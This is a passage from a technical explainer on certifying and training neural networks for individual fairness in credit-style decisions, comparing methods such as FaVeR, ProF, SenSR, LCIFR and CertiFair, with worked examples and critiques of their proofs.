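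FaVeR's loop provably ends, because it changes each unit at most once. But it can end because there are no units left to change, even if counterexamples remain. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that the final network is fair, which only the solver can certify.

Without such a limit, it is hard to know whether a loop like this will finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective* (2023) proves that repeatedly finding and fixing counterexamples eventually ends for linear classifiers and single ReLU units. It also shows that the process may never end for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs. It does not settle whether the process always ends for ReLU networks with bounded inputs, which is the usual case for loan applicants.

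Fayyazi and colleagues tested FaVeR on 26 networks trained on the four public datasets. The solver certified three of them before any repair and the other 23 afterwards, so FaVeR's repair rate was 100% by its own measure. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. In the same study, REGLO repaired 60% of the Bank Marketing networks.

Fayyazi and colleagues also tried choosing units at random for the Bank Marketing networks, which usually made the process slower. The scores therefore save time, but the solver provides the certificate regardless of how FaVeR chooses the units.

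Kim and colleagues found counterexamples in every network they tested, including networks with the same names as the three that FaVeR certified without repair. The networks are probably not identical across the two studies, since some accuracy figures differ a lot (for AC-5, 85.2% against 73.4%), so the conflicting results do not necessarily mean that one of the verifiers is wrong.

### Why the certified networks still disagreed

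Fayyazi and colleagues also drew random pairs of similar people and counted how often the network gave the two people different decisions. After repair, this figure was zero for 19 of the 26 networks. The table shows five of the other seven.

| Network | Solver's answer before repair | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2 | Counterexample | 7.33% | 5.31% |
| AC-3 | Counterexample | 7.00% | 4.67% |
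| AC-5 | Counterexample | 3.77% | 3.67% |
| AC-4 | Certificate | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| BM-4 | Counterexample | 15.00% | 0.33% |

Fayyazi and colleagues do not define "similar" for this measure. If the sampled pairs were similar by the solver's definition, a single disagreement would prove the certificate wrong. So either some of the certificates are wrong, or the sampled pairs are similar in a looser sense.

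The looser sense seems more likely. Before repair, one German Credit network classified the two people differently in 51% of the sampled pairs, far above the 1% to 2% that Huang and colleagues found when they changed only the applicants' sex. This suggests that the people in each pair also differed in other ways.

The certificates probably cover very few pairs. Fayyazi and colleagues checked the relaxed form of individual fairness with an epsilon of 0.01. As the lender example showed, if attributes can take any value within a range, only a network that gives everyone the same decision can meet the relaxed form for every possible applicant. After repair, AC-2 is more accurate than such a network would be, so it does not give everyone the same decision.

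The likely explanation is that the solver treated attributes such as age and working hours as whole numbers. Two whole numbers that differ by no more than 0.01 are equal, so the certificate would cover only people who match exactly on everything except the sensitive attribute. It would not cover two people who work 40 and 41 hours a week, and the network could still treat them differently. Testing the disagreeing pairs against the solver's conditions would confirm or rule out this explanation.

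### ProF: repairing everyone similar to a person

ProF, the method of Ma and colleagues, repairs the network at once for everyone similar to a chosen person. It treats the network as two parts. All the layers except the last turn a person's attributes into a list of numbers called features. The last layer calculates a weighted sum of the features, and the network approves the person if the sum is at least zero.

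The first step changes the layers that produce the features. For each chosen person and each feature, ProF calculates a range guaranteed to contain the feature's value for everyone similar to that person. It then adjusts the weights 200 times to narrow these ranges while keeping the network accurate on a small sample of training data. If the ranges shrank to single points, similar people would have identical features and always get the same decision. In practice, some width remains, so this step alone does not prove that similar people will get the same decision.

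The second step changes only the last layer. For each chosen person x, it requires one of two conditions to hold over all similar people x′:

min f(x′) ≥ 0 or max f(x′) < 0.

The network must therefore approve everyone in the set or refuse everyone in it. ProF looks for the smallest change to the last layer that achieves this for every chosen person's set. It uses a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, each chosen person has one such unknown, which is either 0 or 1 and stands for "refuse everyone" or "approve everyone". These unknowns make such problems slow to solve, but larger networks don't need more of them.

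The solver picks whichever decision needs the smaller change to the weights. Whether the applicants would repay their loans affects this choice only to the extent that the original network already reflects it.

### A worked example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs. The sensitive attribute, x₁, runs from 0 to 8, and the other attribute, x₂, runs from −1 to 1. The network calculates

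h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂.

For a person with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, both features are 4 and y is 0.2, so the network approves. For a person with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, the features are 14 and 2 and y is −0.6, so it refuses. With an epsilon of 1 for x₂, these two people count as similar, so the network violates the relaxed form.

One repair is to replace both weights of 0.1 with a smaller weight, w. The network then approves everyone in the set as long as w(h₁ + h₂) is never more than 1. The size of the change depends on the solver's upper bound on h₁ + h₂.

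| How the solver bounds the features | Largest h₁ + h₂ | Largest safe w | Change to each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each feature | 28 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Symbolic bounds | 19.6 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| The exact set of features | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |

The simplest option is to give the features h₁ and h₂ separate ranges. Each can be as large as 14, so the solver has to allow for a total of 28. But no real person can reach this total, because h₁ is 14 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ is 14 only when x₂ is −1.

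Symbolic bounds are more precise because they keep track of how each feature depends on the inputs:

h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2

h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

When we add these two bounds, x₂ cancels out and the total is at most 1.4x₁ + 8.4. Since x₁ is at most 8, the total is at most 19.6.

The true maximum is 16. If both units are on, the features add up to 2x₁, which is at most 16. If only one is on, the total is at most 12.

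All three repairs make the network fair for this set of people, but the looser bounds require a larger change than necessary, which is more likely to alter decisions about everyone else. ProF uses symbolic bounds, and Ma and colleagues prove that the best repair with these bounds is never larger than the best repair with separate ranges.

Symbolic bounds make the optimisation harder because the solver has to handle products of unknown weight changes and unknown features. ProF avoids this with linear-programming duality. For any given weights, finding the worst-case features is a linear problem, and every linear problem has a dual problem with the same optimal value. The dual replaces the features with new unknowns, so the products disappear.

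### What ProF proves and what it only measures

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies, using nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. For each combination, they repaired the networks for 100 people chosen at random from the training data, rather than for counterexamples found by a verifier. On average, the original networks' decisions were unfair to only about nine of these 100 people, and for Bank Marketing to only one.

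The table shows the average share of people for whom the model's decision depended on the sensitive attribute. The last column comes from 100,000 random combinations of attributes, many of which may not resemble real people.

| Method | The 100 chosen people | Full dataset | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 9.22% | 10.56% | 4.79% |
| Flipped attributes | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.90% |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 3.49% |
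| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 1.31% |
| ProF | 0% | 0.43% | 0.33% |

ProF's proof covers only the chosen people and those similar to them, so it accounts for only the 0% in the table. ProF's other two figures are measured reductions in unfair cases, 95.93% in the full datasets and 93.16% among the random inputs. GRFT, the best of the other methods, reduced unfair cases by 71.44% and 72.67%.

As with FairNNV, the proof adds little in the strict form. If the sensitive attribute is sex, with two possible values, each chosen person has one counterpart, so the guarantee covers only 200 records. A developer who wanted only the strict form could instead set the sensitive input to a constant, though the strict form may not be the right target.

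In the relaxed form, the proof covers many more people. In one test, Adult records counted as similar even if their weekly working hours differed by one. Across six tests of this kind, ProF again succeeded for all the chosen people, and the share of unfair cases in the full datasets fell from 6.68% to 0.52%. Training on flipped attributes reduced that share only to 4.53% and slightly increased the share of unfair cases among the chosen people.

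The measured benefit to everyone else matters more in practice, since the 100 chosen people are a tiny part of any dataset. It probably comes mainly from the first step, which narrows the features for all 100 people, including those the network already treated fairly. This should make the network less sensitive to the attribute in general. The same may not happen with another network or dataset.

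The results also vary widely around the averages. The Compas network with age as the sensitive attribute had by far the most unfair cases, at 44.86% of the dataset, and ProF reduced this to 0.49%. This one result accounts for almost half of the average improvement. For Adult with race as the sensitive attribute, ProF reduced the share from 4.15% to 1.48%, while GRFT reduced it to 0.64%. For Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, 0.79% remained, or about 390 people in the dataset.

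Protecting two attributes at once was harder. The original networks treated 26.26% of people unfairly on average in these tests, and ProF reduced this to 1.85%. When race and age were both protected in Compas, 3.68% of defendants were still treated unfairly, or about 230 of 6,172.

Ma and colleagues also ran four testing programs that search for discriminatory cases. On average, these programs found between 84% and 95% fewer cases after ProF's repair. The exception was again Adult with race as the sensitive attribute, where GRFT's search found 74% as many cases as in the original network. Random sampling can therefore make a repaired network look better than a targeted search does.

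In five of the nine main tests, even the random inputs included some that the repaired network treated unfairly. Each such input is a counterexample, so a sound verifier that checked every possible input could not certify any of those five networks.

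## The case for training with a fairness constraint

ProF and similar methods repair a network after ordinary training has made its decisions depend on sex or race. Other researchers include fairness in the training objective instead, and use the verifier as a final check or as a source of training examples.

They can do this because, as Vidal and Ferry point out, several models often reach almost the same accuracy on a task while relying on different attributes. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between two equally accurate networks, such as Kim and colleagues' AC-1 and AC-5, but training that also measures fairness favours the fairer one.

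Training can also make a network easier to verify. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023) note in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* that proofs about ordinary networks are often vacuous, because the verifier's bound is too loose to rule anything out, even if the network is fair.

### What the penalty weight trades off

Most of these methods train the network to minimise a sum:

accuracy loss + λ × fairness penalty.

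The accuracy loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded outcomes, and the penalty measures how differently the model treats similar people. The developer chooses the penalty weight λ, which sets how much extra error is acceptable for a given reduction in unfairness. If λ is zero, the penalty has no effect and the model is trained in the ordinary way.

Suppose the lender from the earlier sections approves applicants if income + a × g ≥ 5, and the rule fits past records best when a is 2. Let the accuracy loss be (a − 2)² and the penalty a². The sum is then smallest at

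a = 2 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a falls to 1, and g changes the decision for incomes between 4 and 5. With λ = 9, a falls to 0.2, and the band runs only from 4.8 to 5. The band never disappears, however large λ is, so the lender always breaks the strict form of individual fairness. If the penalty were the absolute value of a instead of its square, a would reach zero at λ = 4 and the band would disappear.

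A network can also lower the penalty by giving everyone the same answer. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) found that this happens when the penalty's weight is too large. The paper advises developers to raise the weight until accuracy drops below what they need.

The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that penalties make it easy to explore compromises between accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) favours explicit constraints, where the developer sets a limit on unfairness and minimises the accuracy loss within it. The right penalty weight can vary between datasets, while with a limit the developer specifies the goal directly. For individual fairness,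 however, Vidal and Ferry say that enforcing a constraint on every pair of similar people is generally intractable, so most methods train on an approximation.

### Training against the worst similar person

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) introduced SenSR in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. The method uses a variant of the metric form of individual fairness, with a distance learned from data.

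For the Adult dataset, they first fitted a simple model that predicts a person's sex from the other attributes. They then defined a distance that ignores differences in sex, in race, and in the combination of other attributes that this model uses to predict sex. Two people can therefore count as similar even if they differ in ways that typically separate men from women. Unlike the strict form, this covers proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a sensitive attribute.

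Each training step has three parts:

1. For each person in a small batch, SenSR searches for a change in attributes that makes the model's error as large as possible. It charges for the distance moved, so changes that the fair distance ignores are free.
2. It adjusts the charge to keep the average distance within a budget.
3. It updates the network to reduce the error on the altered people, keeping their original recorded outcomes.

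The worst-case error replaces the accuracy loss, so SenSR has no separate penalty.

Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on ten random splits of Adult. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for the two outcomes, fell from 82.9% with ordinary training to 78.9% with SenSR. A model that gives everyone the same answer would score 50%. The share of people whose decision depended on their recorded sex or race fell from 13.5% to 1.6%. Changing "husband" to "wife" altered 15.2% of decisions with ordinary training and 6.6% with SenSR, although SenSR's distance measure did not use that attribute directly.

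A simpler method, which removes the sensitive directions from the data before training, cut the first share to zero and kept balanced accuracy at 82.7%. But changing "husband" to "wife" still altered 13.2% of its decisions. SenSR therefore sacrifices more accuracy than necessary to achieve the strict form, and its advantage is that it handles proxies better.

SenSR has a statistical guarantee. If some available model is both fair and accurate, and the learned distance is close to the right one, then with enough data the trained model's average error will rise only slightly when people's attributes change in ways the distance treats as small. The guarantee is about average error, so the model can still treat some individuals unfairly. It also assumes that training finds the best possible model, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

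*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) refines the penalty by comparing each person's score with a weighted average of the scores of similar people and penalising the squared gap. With this penalty, 17.7% of test cases on the Adult dataset had a gap above 0.005, at a balanced accuracy of 73.5%. SenSR reached a balanced accuracy of 76.7% but left 50.0% of cases above that threshold. An older penalty on pairs of people did almost as well, with 18.0% of cases above the threshold and the same balanced accuracy after rounding.

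The new penalty's main benefit is that it measures a gap for each person, which shows whom the model treats inconsistently. Zhao and Ng acknowledge that this measure can miss unfairness. If the model gives a person a score of 0.5 and two equally similar neighbours scores of 0.2 and 0.8, that person's gap is zero. The gap is also zero for anyone with no similar people in the dataset.

### Why a low penalty is not a proof

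SenSR uses gradient search to look for the similar person for whom the model's error is largest, making a series of small changes that each increase the error. The search can stop at a bad case and miss a worse one, so it can underestimate how unfair the model is. It also starts from people in the training data, so it may never reach applicants who are unlike them.

In a second experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network to rate words as positive or negative and checked whether it gave people's names the same score. With ordinary training, the average scores of typically white and typically African-American names differed by 7.01. SenSR reduced the difference to 0.30 when it learned its distance from about 11,000 baby names, and to 0.11 when it learned it from the 94 test names themselves.

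Yurochkin and colleagues then compared the scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food". The gap was 4.10 with ordinary training, 0.23 with the long list of names and 1.11 with the short one. The short-list version had looked fairest on the names but was less fair than the long-list version on this new test, which they call fairness over-fitting.

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) shows the same weakness with a verifier. The paper divides the input space of the Adult dataset into partitions, one for each combination of categorical attributes such as occupation and marital status. In one test, the verifier found no fairness violations near the training data, but when it searched the whole input space, only 66% of the partitions were free of violations.

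### Certifying one person at a time

LCIFR, the method of Ruoss and colleagues, produces a proof for each individual. It splits the model between two parties. A data producer trains an encoder, which turns a person's attributes into a list of 20 numbers called a representation. A data consumer, such as another team in the same company, trains a classifier on the representations. A regulator writes a logical rule that defines who counts as similar, such as two people who match on every category except race and differ only slightly in their numerical attributes.

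The encoder's training objective has the usual form, with a penalty whenever a similar person's representation lies more than a set distance away. As in SenSR, a gradient search finds these people, so training alone proves nothing. The certificate comes afterwards, in two steps:

1. The producer solves a mixed-integer program to find the greatest distance, r, between the applicant's representation and that of anyone similar.
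2. The consumer proves that the classifier gives the same decision for every representation within r.

Together, these steps prove that the applicant and everyone similar get the same decision. The consumer doesn't need to know the similarity rule or the applicant's original attributes. Some fairly treated applicants will not get a certificate, because the region within r also contains representations that no similar person has.

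The guarantee is local, as Zhang and Sun note in a later comparison of such methods, but it can cover new applicants. A certificate took 0.02 to 1.23 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, so a bank could check every applicant before deciding.

The table shows results for the relaxed form. Two people counted as similar if their numerical attributes differed by at most 0.3 standard deviations (about four years of age in the Adult dataset), regardless of their sensitive attributes. The Health dataset contains insurance records, and the Law School dataset is used to predict who passes the bar exam.

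| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Majority-class accuracy | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3% | 81.3% | 75.4% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| Compas | 65.6% | 63.7% | 55.6% | 30.9% | 75.6% |
| German Credit | 76.0% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Health | 80.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% | 24.7% | 97.3% |
| Law School | 84.4% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

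The Health dataset provides the best evidence for the method. LCIFR certified almost all of the 43,683 test patients without losing accuracy, and the model was far more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. The German Credit model was slightly less accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer, so its certificates are worth little. On Law School, Ruoss and colleagues used a small penalty weight, which they say explains the low certification rate.

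*FETA* (2022), which also combines training with fairness checks at prediction time, reports higher accuracy than LCIFR on German Credit and Law School but lower accuracy on a version of Adult.

### Guarantees over every possible person

In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) wanted a global guarantee that the scores of any two people within a distance ε of each other differ by at most δ. The scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, and the distance can be a learned one like SenSR's.

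The check uses a mixed-integer program that describes two copies of the network and maximises the difference between their scores. The solver keeps an upper limit on the maximum difference and tightens it over time, so users can stop the solver at any point and still have a valid guarantee.

They use the same kind of program during training. For each person x in a batch, the solver finds the similar person x* whose score differs most from that of x. Training then minimises

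λ × accuracy loss + (1 − λ) × |f(x) − f(x*)|.

A higher λ therefore means less emphasis on fairness. Benussi and colleagues trained normally for the first half of the process and set λ to 0.5 for the second. Since the training step covers only people similar to those in the data, the global guarantee comes from a separate check of the finished network.

They compared this method with SenSR and with removing the sensitive attributes, using four datasets and networks of up to two hidden layers and 64 units. Removing the attributes worked worst, because other attributes still carried the same information. For networks with more than one hidden layer, this method's certified score differences were on average 27,739 times smaller than SenSR's, and balanced accuracy rose slightly.

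Such a large ratio may be misleading, because a few networks with differences close to zero can dominate an average. If SenSR's limit were 0.5, a network 27,739 times better would have a limit of about 0.00002. By the chain argument from the lender example, people linked by a series of small steps would then all have nearly the same score. As with REGLO, though, a guarantee about scores does not guarantee equal decisions.

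CertiFair does aim for equal decisions, in the strict or the relaxed form, over every possible input. Its verifier joins two copies of the network and searches for a violation, much as Fairify does. Khedr and Shoukry also propose two training penalties. One uses a provable bound on the worst error among people similar to each training example. The other, a global penalty, aims to limit the largest score difference between any two similar people.

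The global penalty, however, drops the condition that the two people must be similar. In the lender's original rule, income + 2g, two people who differ only in g have scores 2 apart. The largest difference between any two people is 12, from an income of 0 with g = 0 to an income of 10 with g = 1. The penalty would be based on the 12, 10 of which comes from income.

Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network is fair if this bound reaches zero, which can only happen if the network gives everyone the same score. In practice, the penalty discourages heavy reliance on any attribute, while the accuracy loss preserves reliance on attributes that predict the outcome well. The proof of fairness then has to come from the verifier.

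### What CertiFair's 96% measures

Khedr and Shoukry report that global individual fairness can improve by 96% without a significant drop in accuracy. The figure is in percentage points and comes from the Adult dataset, where the share of partitions without a counterexample rose from 1.77% to 97.86% under the strict form.

These percentages are shares of partitions rather than people. Each combination of categories counts equally, whether it describes thousands of people or nobody, and a single counterexample makes a partition fail. The ordinary network may therefore have treated most people fairly despite its score of 1.77%. The network trained with the fairness constraint still had violations in about 2% of partitions, so it did not qualify for a global certificate.

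Accuracy fell from 84.55% to 82.33%, which removed about a quarter of the network's advantage over a model that gives everyone the same answer. The network still gave 18% of people a positive prediction, compared with 21% before, so it had not become such a model.

Under the relaxed form, another Adult network passed in every partition, with an accuracy of 82.34%. If numerical attributes can take any value in their range, the chain argument applies within each partition, so the network must give the same decision to everyone who shares the same categories, whatever their age or weekly working hours. It can be accurate only because categories such as occupation and marital status predict income well.

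The table shows how the penalty weight affected a German Credit network under the relaxed form. The test set had about 300 people, so one percentage point of accuracy is about three people.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Partitions without a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74.33% | 8.64% |
| 0.005 | 72.33% | 66.66% |
| 0.01 | 73.00% | 95.06% |
| 0.02 | 72.6% | 98.76% |
| 0.05 | 66.33% | 100% |

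Most of the improvement reduced accuracy only slightly. But the network passed in the last few partitions only when its accuracy fell below the 70% that a lender would expect from calling everyone a good risk.

### Guarantees for a population

Wicker and colleagues argue that global guarantees waste effort on people who will never apply, such as a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. A purely local guarantee is too narrow, because it covers only people who resemble those in the data. They propose an intermediate guarantee that covers whole populations.

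A person's score can differ from the scores of similar people. The proof gives an upper bound on the average, across people, of the largest such difference for each person. This bound holds for the population in the data and for every population close to it. Two populations are close if small changes to people's attributes, on average, would turn one into the other.

They tested three penalties based on this idea on US census data, using networks with two layers of 256 units. The table shows the results for predicting whether a person has a job, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

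| Training method | Accuracy | Proven bound on the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute removed | 80.9% | 0.999 |
| SenSR | 74.3% | 0.639 |
| Penalty on a local bound | 74.3% | 0.178 |
| Penalty on a lower estimate for nearby populations | 73.8% | 0.091 |
| Penalty on an upper bound for nearby populations | 72.4% | 0.067 |

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.999 rules out almost nothing, but it doesn't show that the first network is unfair. The third network is as accurate as SenSR's and has a much lower bound, so here training with provable bounds reduced accuracy no more than a method without them did.

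The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it covers only an average. The average could be 0.067 even if almost 7% of people faced the largest possible difference and everyone else faced none. The bound also comes from a sample of 1,000 people. By Wicker and colleagues' formula for sampling error, the figure for the full population could be about 0.04 higher at 95% confidence.

The guarantee is most useful when a model is used in a new setting. In another test, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on data from California and applied them to data from other states. Their upper bounds held for the other states and were reasonably tight, especially for networks trained with these penalties.

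### Why certified training is slower and more restrictive

Certified training has to calculate a provable bound every time it updates the network. Benussi and colleagues solve a separate mixed-integer program for each person in each batch, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Their training took about three hours on average for networks of at most 64 units per layer. They argue that an organisation has to spend this time only once.

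Wicker and colleagues save time by using looser bounds. For each person, they define a box of attribute values that contains everyone similar to that person, then calculate a range for each unit in turn. This takes about as long as running the network twice. They trained a network of 4,096 units this way in under an hour on a laptop.

But separate ranges are loose, as the worked example for ProF showed, and in training they can penalise a fair network. Suppose a network calculates h₁ = income + g and h₂ = g, and its score is h₁ − h₂, which equals the applicant's income. At an income of 4, separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ allow any score from 3 to 5, although the actual score is always 4. Training would push the network away from a rule that already ignores g.

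This problem grows with the size of the network, because each layer adds to the overestimate. Wicker and colleagues found that their bounds rose steadily as networks got larger, but they caution that the larger networks were not necessarily less fair. To get a low bound, training has to favour networks that are easy to analyse, which rules out some that are both fair and more accurate. In a second census task, predicting income, the strictest penalty reduced accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. The experiment doesn't show how much of that loss came from the fairness requirement and how much from loose bounds.

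## The case for keeping a model fair at every training step

A network trained with a fairness penalty still needs a check at the end, because a low penalty doesn't prove that the network is fair. Zhang and Sun propose a way to avoid that check. If a network is fair before training and every update keeps it fair, it will be fair when training ends. Programmers use the same reasoning to prove that a condition holds throughout a loop, by showing that it holds at the start and that each pass preserves it.

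The method aims for the strict form of individual fairness over every possible input. Zhang and Sun presented it on 16 October 2025 at SPLASH, a software conference in Singapore. On the project's website, they write that the final model is fair because "it was never allowed to become unfair".

### Starting with a fair network

A network with every weight at zero is fair, but it can hardly learn, because changing almost any single weight has no effect on the score while the others are zero. Zhang and Sun therefore start from tiny random weights. In their example, each weight is either e⁻¹⁰ or −e⁻¹⁰ (about ±0.000045).

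Small weights do not automatically make a network fair, so they ran Fairify on the starting network for each of their six datasets. Fairify certified all six, taking between 2.3 minutes for German Credit and 38.1 minutes for Adult. They report that on an ordinary trained Adult network, Fairify got through only 21 of 16,000 boxes in 178 minutes, finding violations in 15 and leaving six undecided.

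The starting networks are easy to certify because they probably give everyone the same answer. Their weights are so small that the constant in the last layer outweighs everything that depends on the applicant.

### Which updates keep a network fair

The argument relies on two lemmas. The first is that a network is fair if every unit feeding its output is fair, meaning that the unit's value never depends on the sensitive attribute. The output has no other inputs, so it cannot depend on the attribute either.

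A score can be independent of g even when the units it is computed from depend on g. In the earlier example, h₁ = income + g and h₂ = g, so the score h₁ − h₂ equals income.

The second lemma concerns updates. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the weight rose slightly. Zhang and Sun argue that an update keeps a fair network fair if the gradient for each weight θ meets one of two conditions for every x:

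- the gradients for the different sensitive values add up to zero: Σₛ ∂f(x, s)/∂θ = 0
- the gradients are the same for all sensitive values: ∂f(x, s₁)/∂θ = ∂f(x, s₂)/∂θ

Suppose the lender's score is w × income + a × g − b, where g is now −1 or 1 and a starts at zero. The gradient for w is the applicant's income, which is the same for both values of g, so w meets the second condition. The gradient for a is g, which is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, so a meets the first condition.

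The first condition only helps if both values of g carry equal weight in the update, which is rare in real data. Suppose four of the lender's five borrowers with g = 1 repaid, but two of the five with g = −1 did. The network starts by giving everyone a 50% chance of repaying. With a standard accuracy loss, each borrower pushes a by g × 0.5 if they repaid and by g × (−0.5) if they did not. The pushes add up to 2, so a rises above zero and the score starts to depend on g.

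### Replacing the sensitive attribute at random

Zhang and Sun deal with this by randomly changing the sensitive attribute during training. The technique, randomised response, comes from a 1965 proposal by Stanley Warner for surveys with embarrassing questions. Each time training uses a record, the true value i stays or gives way to another value j with probability

P(j | i) = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1) if j = i, and 1 / (e^γ + k − 1) otherwise,

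where k is the number of possible values. A higher γ means that the true value stays more often. The table shows the effect on the lender's ten borrowers.

| Setting | Chance that the true value stays | Expected push on a |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2.00 |
| γ = 3 | 95% | 1.81 |
| γ = 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| γ = 0 | 50% | 0 |

Only γ = 0 removes the push, because the recorded sex is then a coin toss and training gets no information about the borrowers' real sex. Any higher value weakens the link between sex and repayment in the data without removing it.

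Zhang and Sun propose to find γ before training by solving a set of equations that make the expected gradients zero. The set can have one equation for each affected weight but only one unknown, so a solution may not exist. The gradients also change after every update, while γ stays fixed. Zhang and Sun do not report which γ they used in their experiments.

### Results on test data

Zhang and Sun trained networks with five hidden layers and 124 units, and kept 20% of each dataset for testing. They changed each test person's sensitive attribute and counted how often the decision stayed the same. They compared their method with ordinary training, with LCIFR, and with the methods of Benussi and colleagues and those of Wicker and colleagues, which certify limits on score differences.

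| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary | LCIFR | Benussi and colleagues | Wicker and colleagues | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 96.80% | 100% | 92.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Adult, race | 96.64% | 100% | 99.22% | 100% | 100% |
| Adult, sex | 96.36% | 100% | 94.68% | 99.72% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 84.19% | 99.94% | 96.93% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, age | 88.50% | 100% | 83.50% | 100% | 100% |
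| German Credit, sex | 87.00% | 100% | 90.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Compas, race | 90.11% | 100% | 95.71% | 100% | 100% |
| Health, sex | 64.10% | 99.10% | 96.61% | 100% | 100% |
| Law School, sex | 25.60% | 51.10% | 98.62% | 90.36% | 100% |

With the new method, no decision about a test person changed in any of the nine comparisons. The result also held for other network layouts, from a single hidden layer of 16 units to nine hidden layers.

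The largest gap is on Law School, where the share of unchanged decisions was 25.60% with ordinary training, 51.10% with LCIFR and 100% with the new method. With LCIFR, 2,191 of about 4,480 test students would have got a different prediction if their recorded sex had been different.

The figure for ordinary training is hard to believe, however. Suppose men and women with the same other attributes are about equally common and pass the bar at similar rates. If changing a student's sex changes the prediction for 74.4% of students, the network can be correct for only about half of them. Its overall accuracy then cannot exceed about 63%, but the reported accuracy is 84.41%. Men and women in this dataset may differ greatly in their other attributes, or the 25.60% may count students with a certificate, which is what Ruoss and colleagues measured, instead of students whose prediction stayed the same.

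On the other datasets, the new method's advantage over the best alternatives is small. LCIFR also reached 100% in six of the nine comparisons, and the method of Wicker and colleagues did so in seven. Small percentages can still matter in a large dataset. LCIFR reached 99.10% on Health, but the prediction still depended on sex for 393 patients.

Training with the new method for a hundred passes through the Adult data took about 122 seconds, only 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. These times exclude the 38 minutes that Fairify needed to certify the starting network. With certification included, the new method takes almost five times as long as LCIFR, though a developer could reuse a certified starting network.

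### Why the proof does not guarantee a fair network

Zhang and Sun describe their trained networks as formally proven fair and treat the test results as a confirmation. The proof has three gaps.

Fairify certifies equal decisions. The lemma about updates assumes more than this, namely that two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute get exactly the same score. A network can satisfy the first without the second. Suppose the lender starts with

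0.001 × income + 0.002 × g + 1 ≥ 0,

with g equal to 0 or 1 again. This rule approves everyone, so Fairify would certify it. Now suppose an update changes only the constant, from 1 to −0.005. The gradient for the constant is 1 for every applicant, so the update meets the second condition. But the new rule is the same as income + 2g ≥ 5, the discriminatory rule that the lender had in the first place.

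The starting networks can have the same problem. Their weights on the sensitive attribute are tiny but not zero, so changing that attribute can change their scores slightly even though it does not change their decisions.

The lemma also relies on a first-order approximation, which treats the score as a straight-line function of the weights. That works for very small updates, but it can miss a ReLU unit that is about to switch on. Take a network with incomes from 0 to 10 and

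h₁ = ReLU(w × income)

h₂ = ReLU(h₁ + g − 11.5)

score = h₁ − 20h₂ − 5.

When w is 1, h₂ is zero for everyone. The network approves applicants with an income of at least 5 regardless of g, and every gradient is the same for both values of g. If an update raises w to 1.1, an applicant with an income of 10 and g = 0 scores 6 and gets the loan. For the same applicant with g = 1, h₂ is no longer zero, the score is −4 and the loan is refused. Smaller updates would make each error smaller, but training involves thousands of updates.

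The last gap is that the main theorem shows only that the network "is expected to be" fair after one update, and an actual update can differ from the average. In the lender's case, setting γ to 0 makes the expected push on *a* equal to zero, but the actual push depends on ten coin tosses. The positive and negative pushes cancel exactly about 25% of the time. The other 75% of the time, the score depends on g after the first update.

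Zhang and Sun limit these deviations with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance that a random quantity lies far from its average. For an update based on δ records, the chance that a unit's value changes by more than τ is at most

σ² / (δτ²),

where σ² is the variance. They point out that a larger δ makes large deviations rarer. With the batches of 64 records in their experiments, the chance of a change greater than half of σ is at most 6.25%. For changes smaller than an eighth of σ, the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out. The strict form needs the change caused by the sensitive attribute to be harmless every time, and no batch size achieves that.

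The more updates training takes, the more likely it is that at least one will make the network unfair. A hundred passes through the Adult training data in batches of 64 take roughly 40,000 updates. If each update independently had a 99.99% chance of keeping the network fair, the chance that all of them did would be about 2%. A later update could make the network fair again, but the network would still not have been fair at every step.

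The paper nevertheless ends its argument with a proposition that the trained network is "guaranteed" to be fair if the starting network is. It gives no separate proof of this, and its earlier results support only the weaker claim that, under certain conditions, a small update leaves the network fair on average.

The trained networks may still be fair. If the sensitive attribute is close to random noise during training, it does not help predict the outcome, so its influence should stay small. That would explain the test results without relying on the proof. But even a slight influence can violate the strict form of fairness for someone very close to the cut-off.

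### What a check of the trained networks would add

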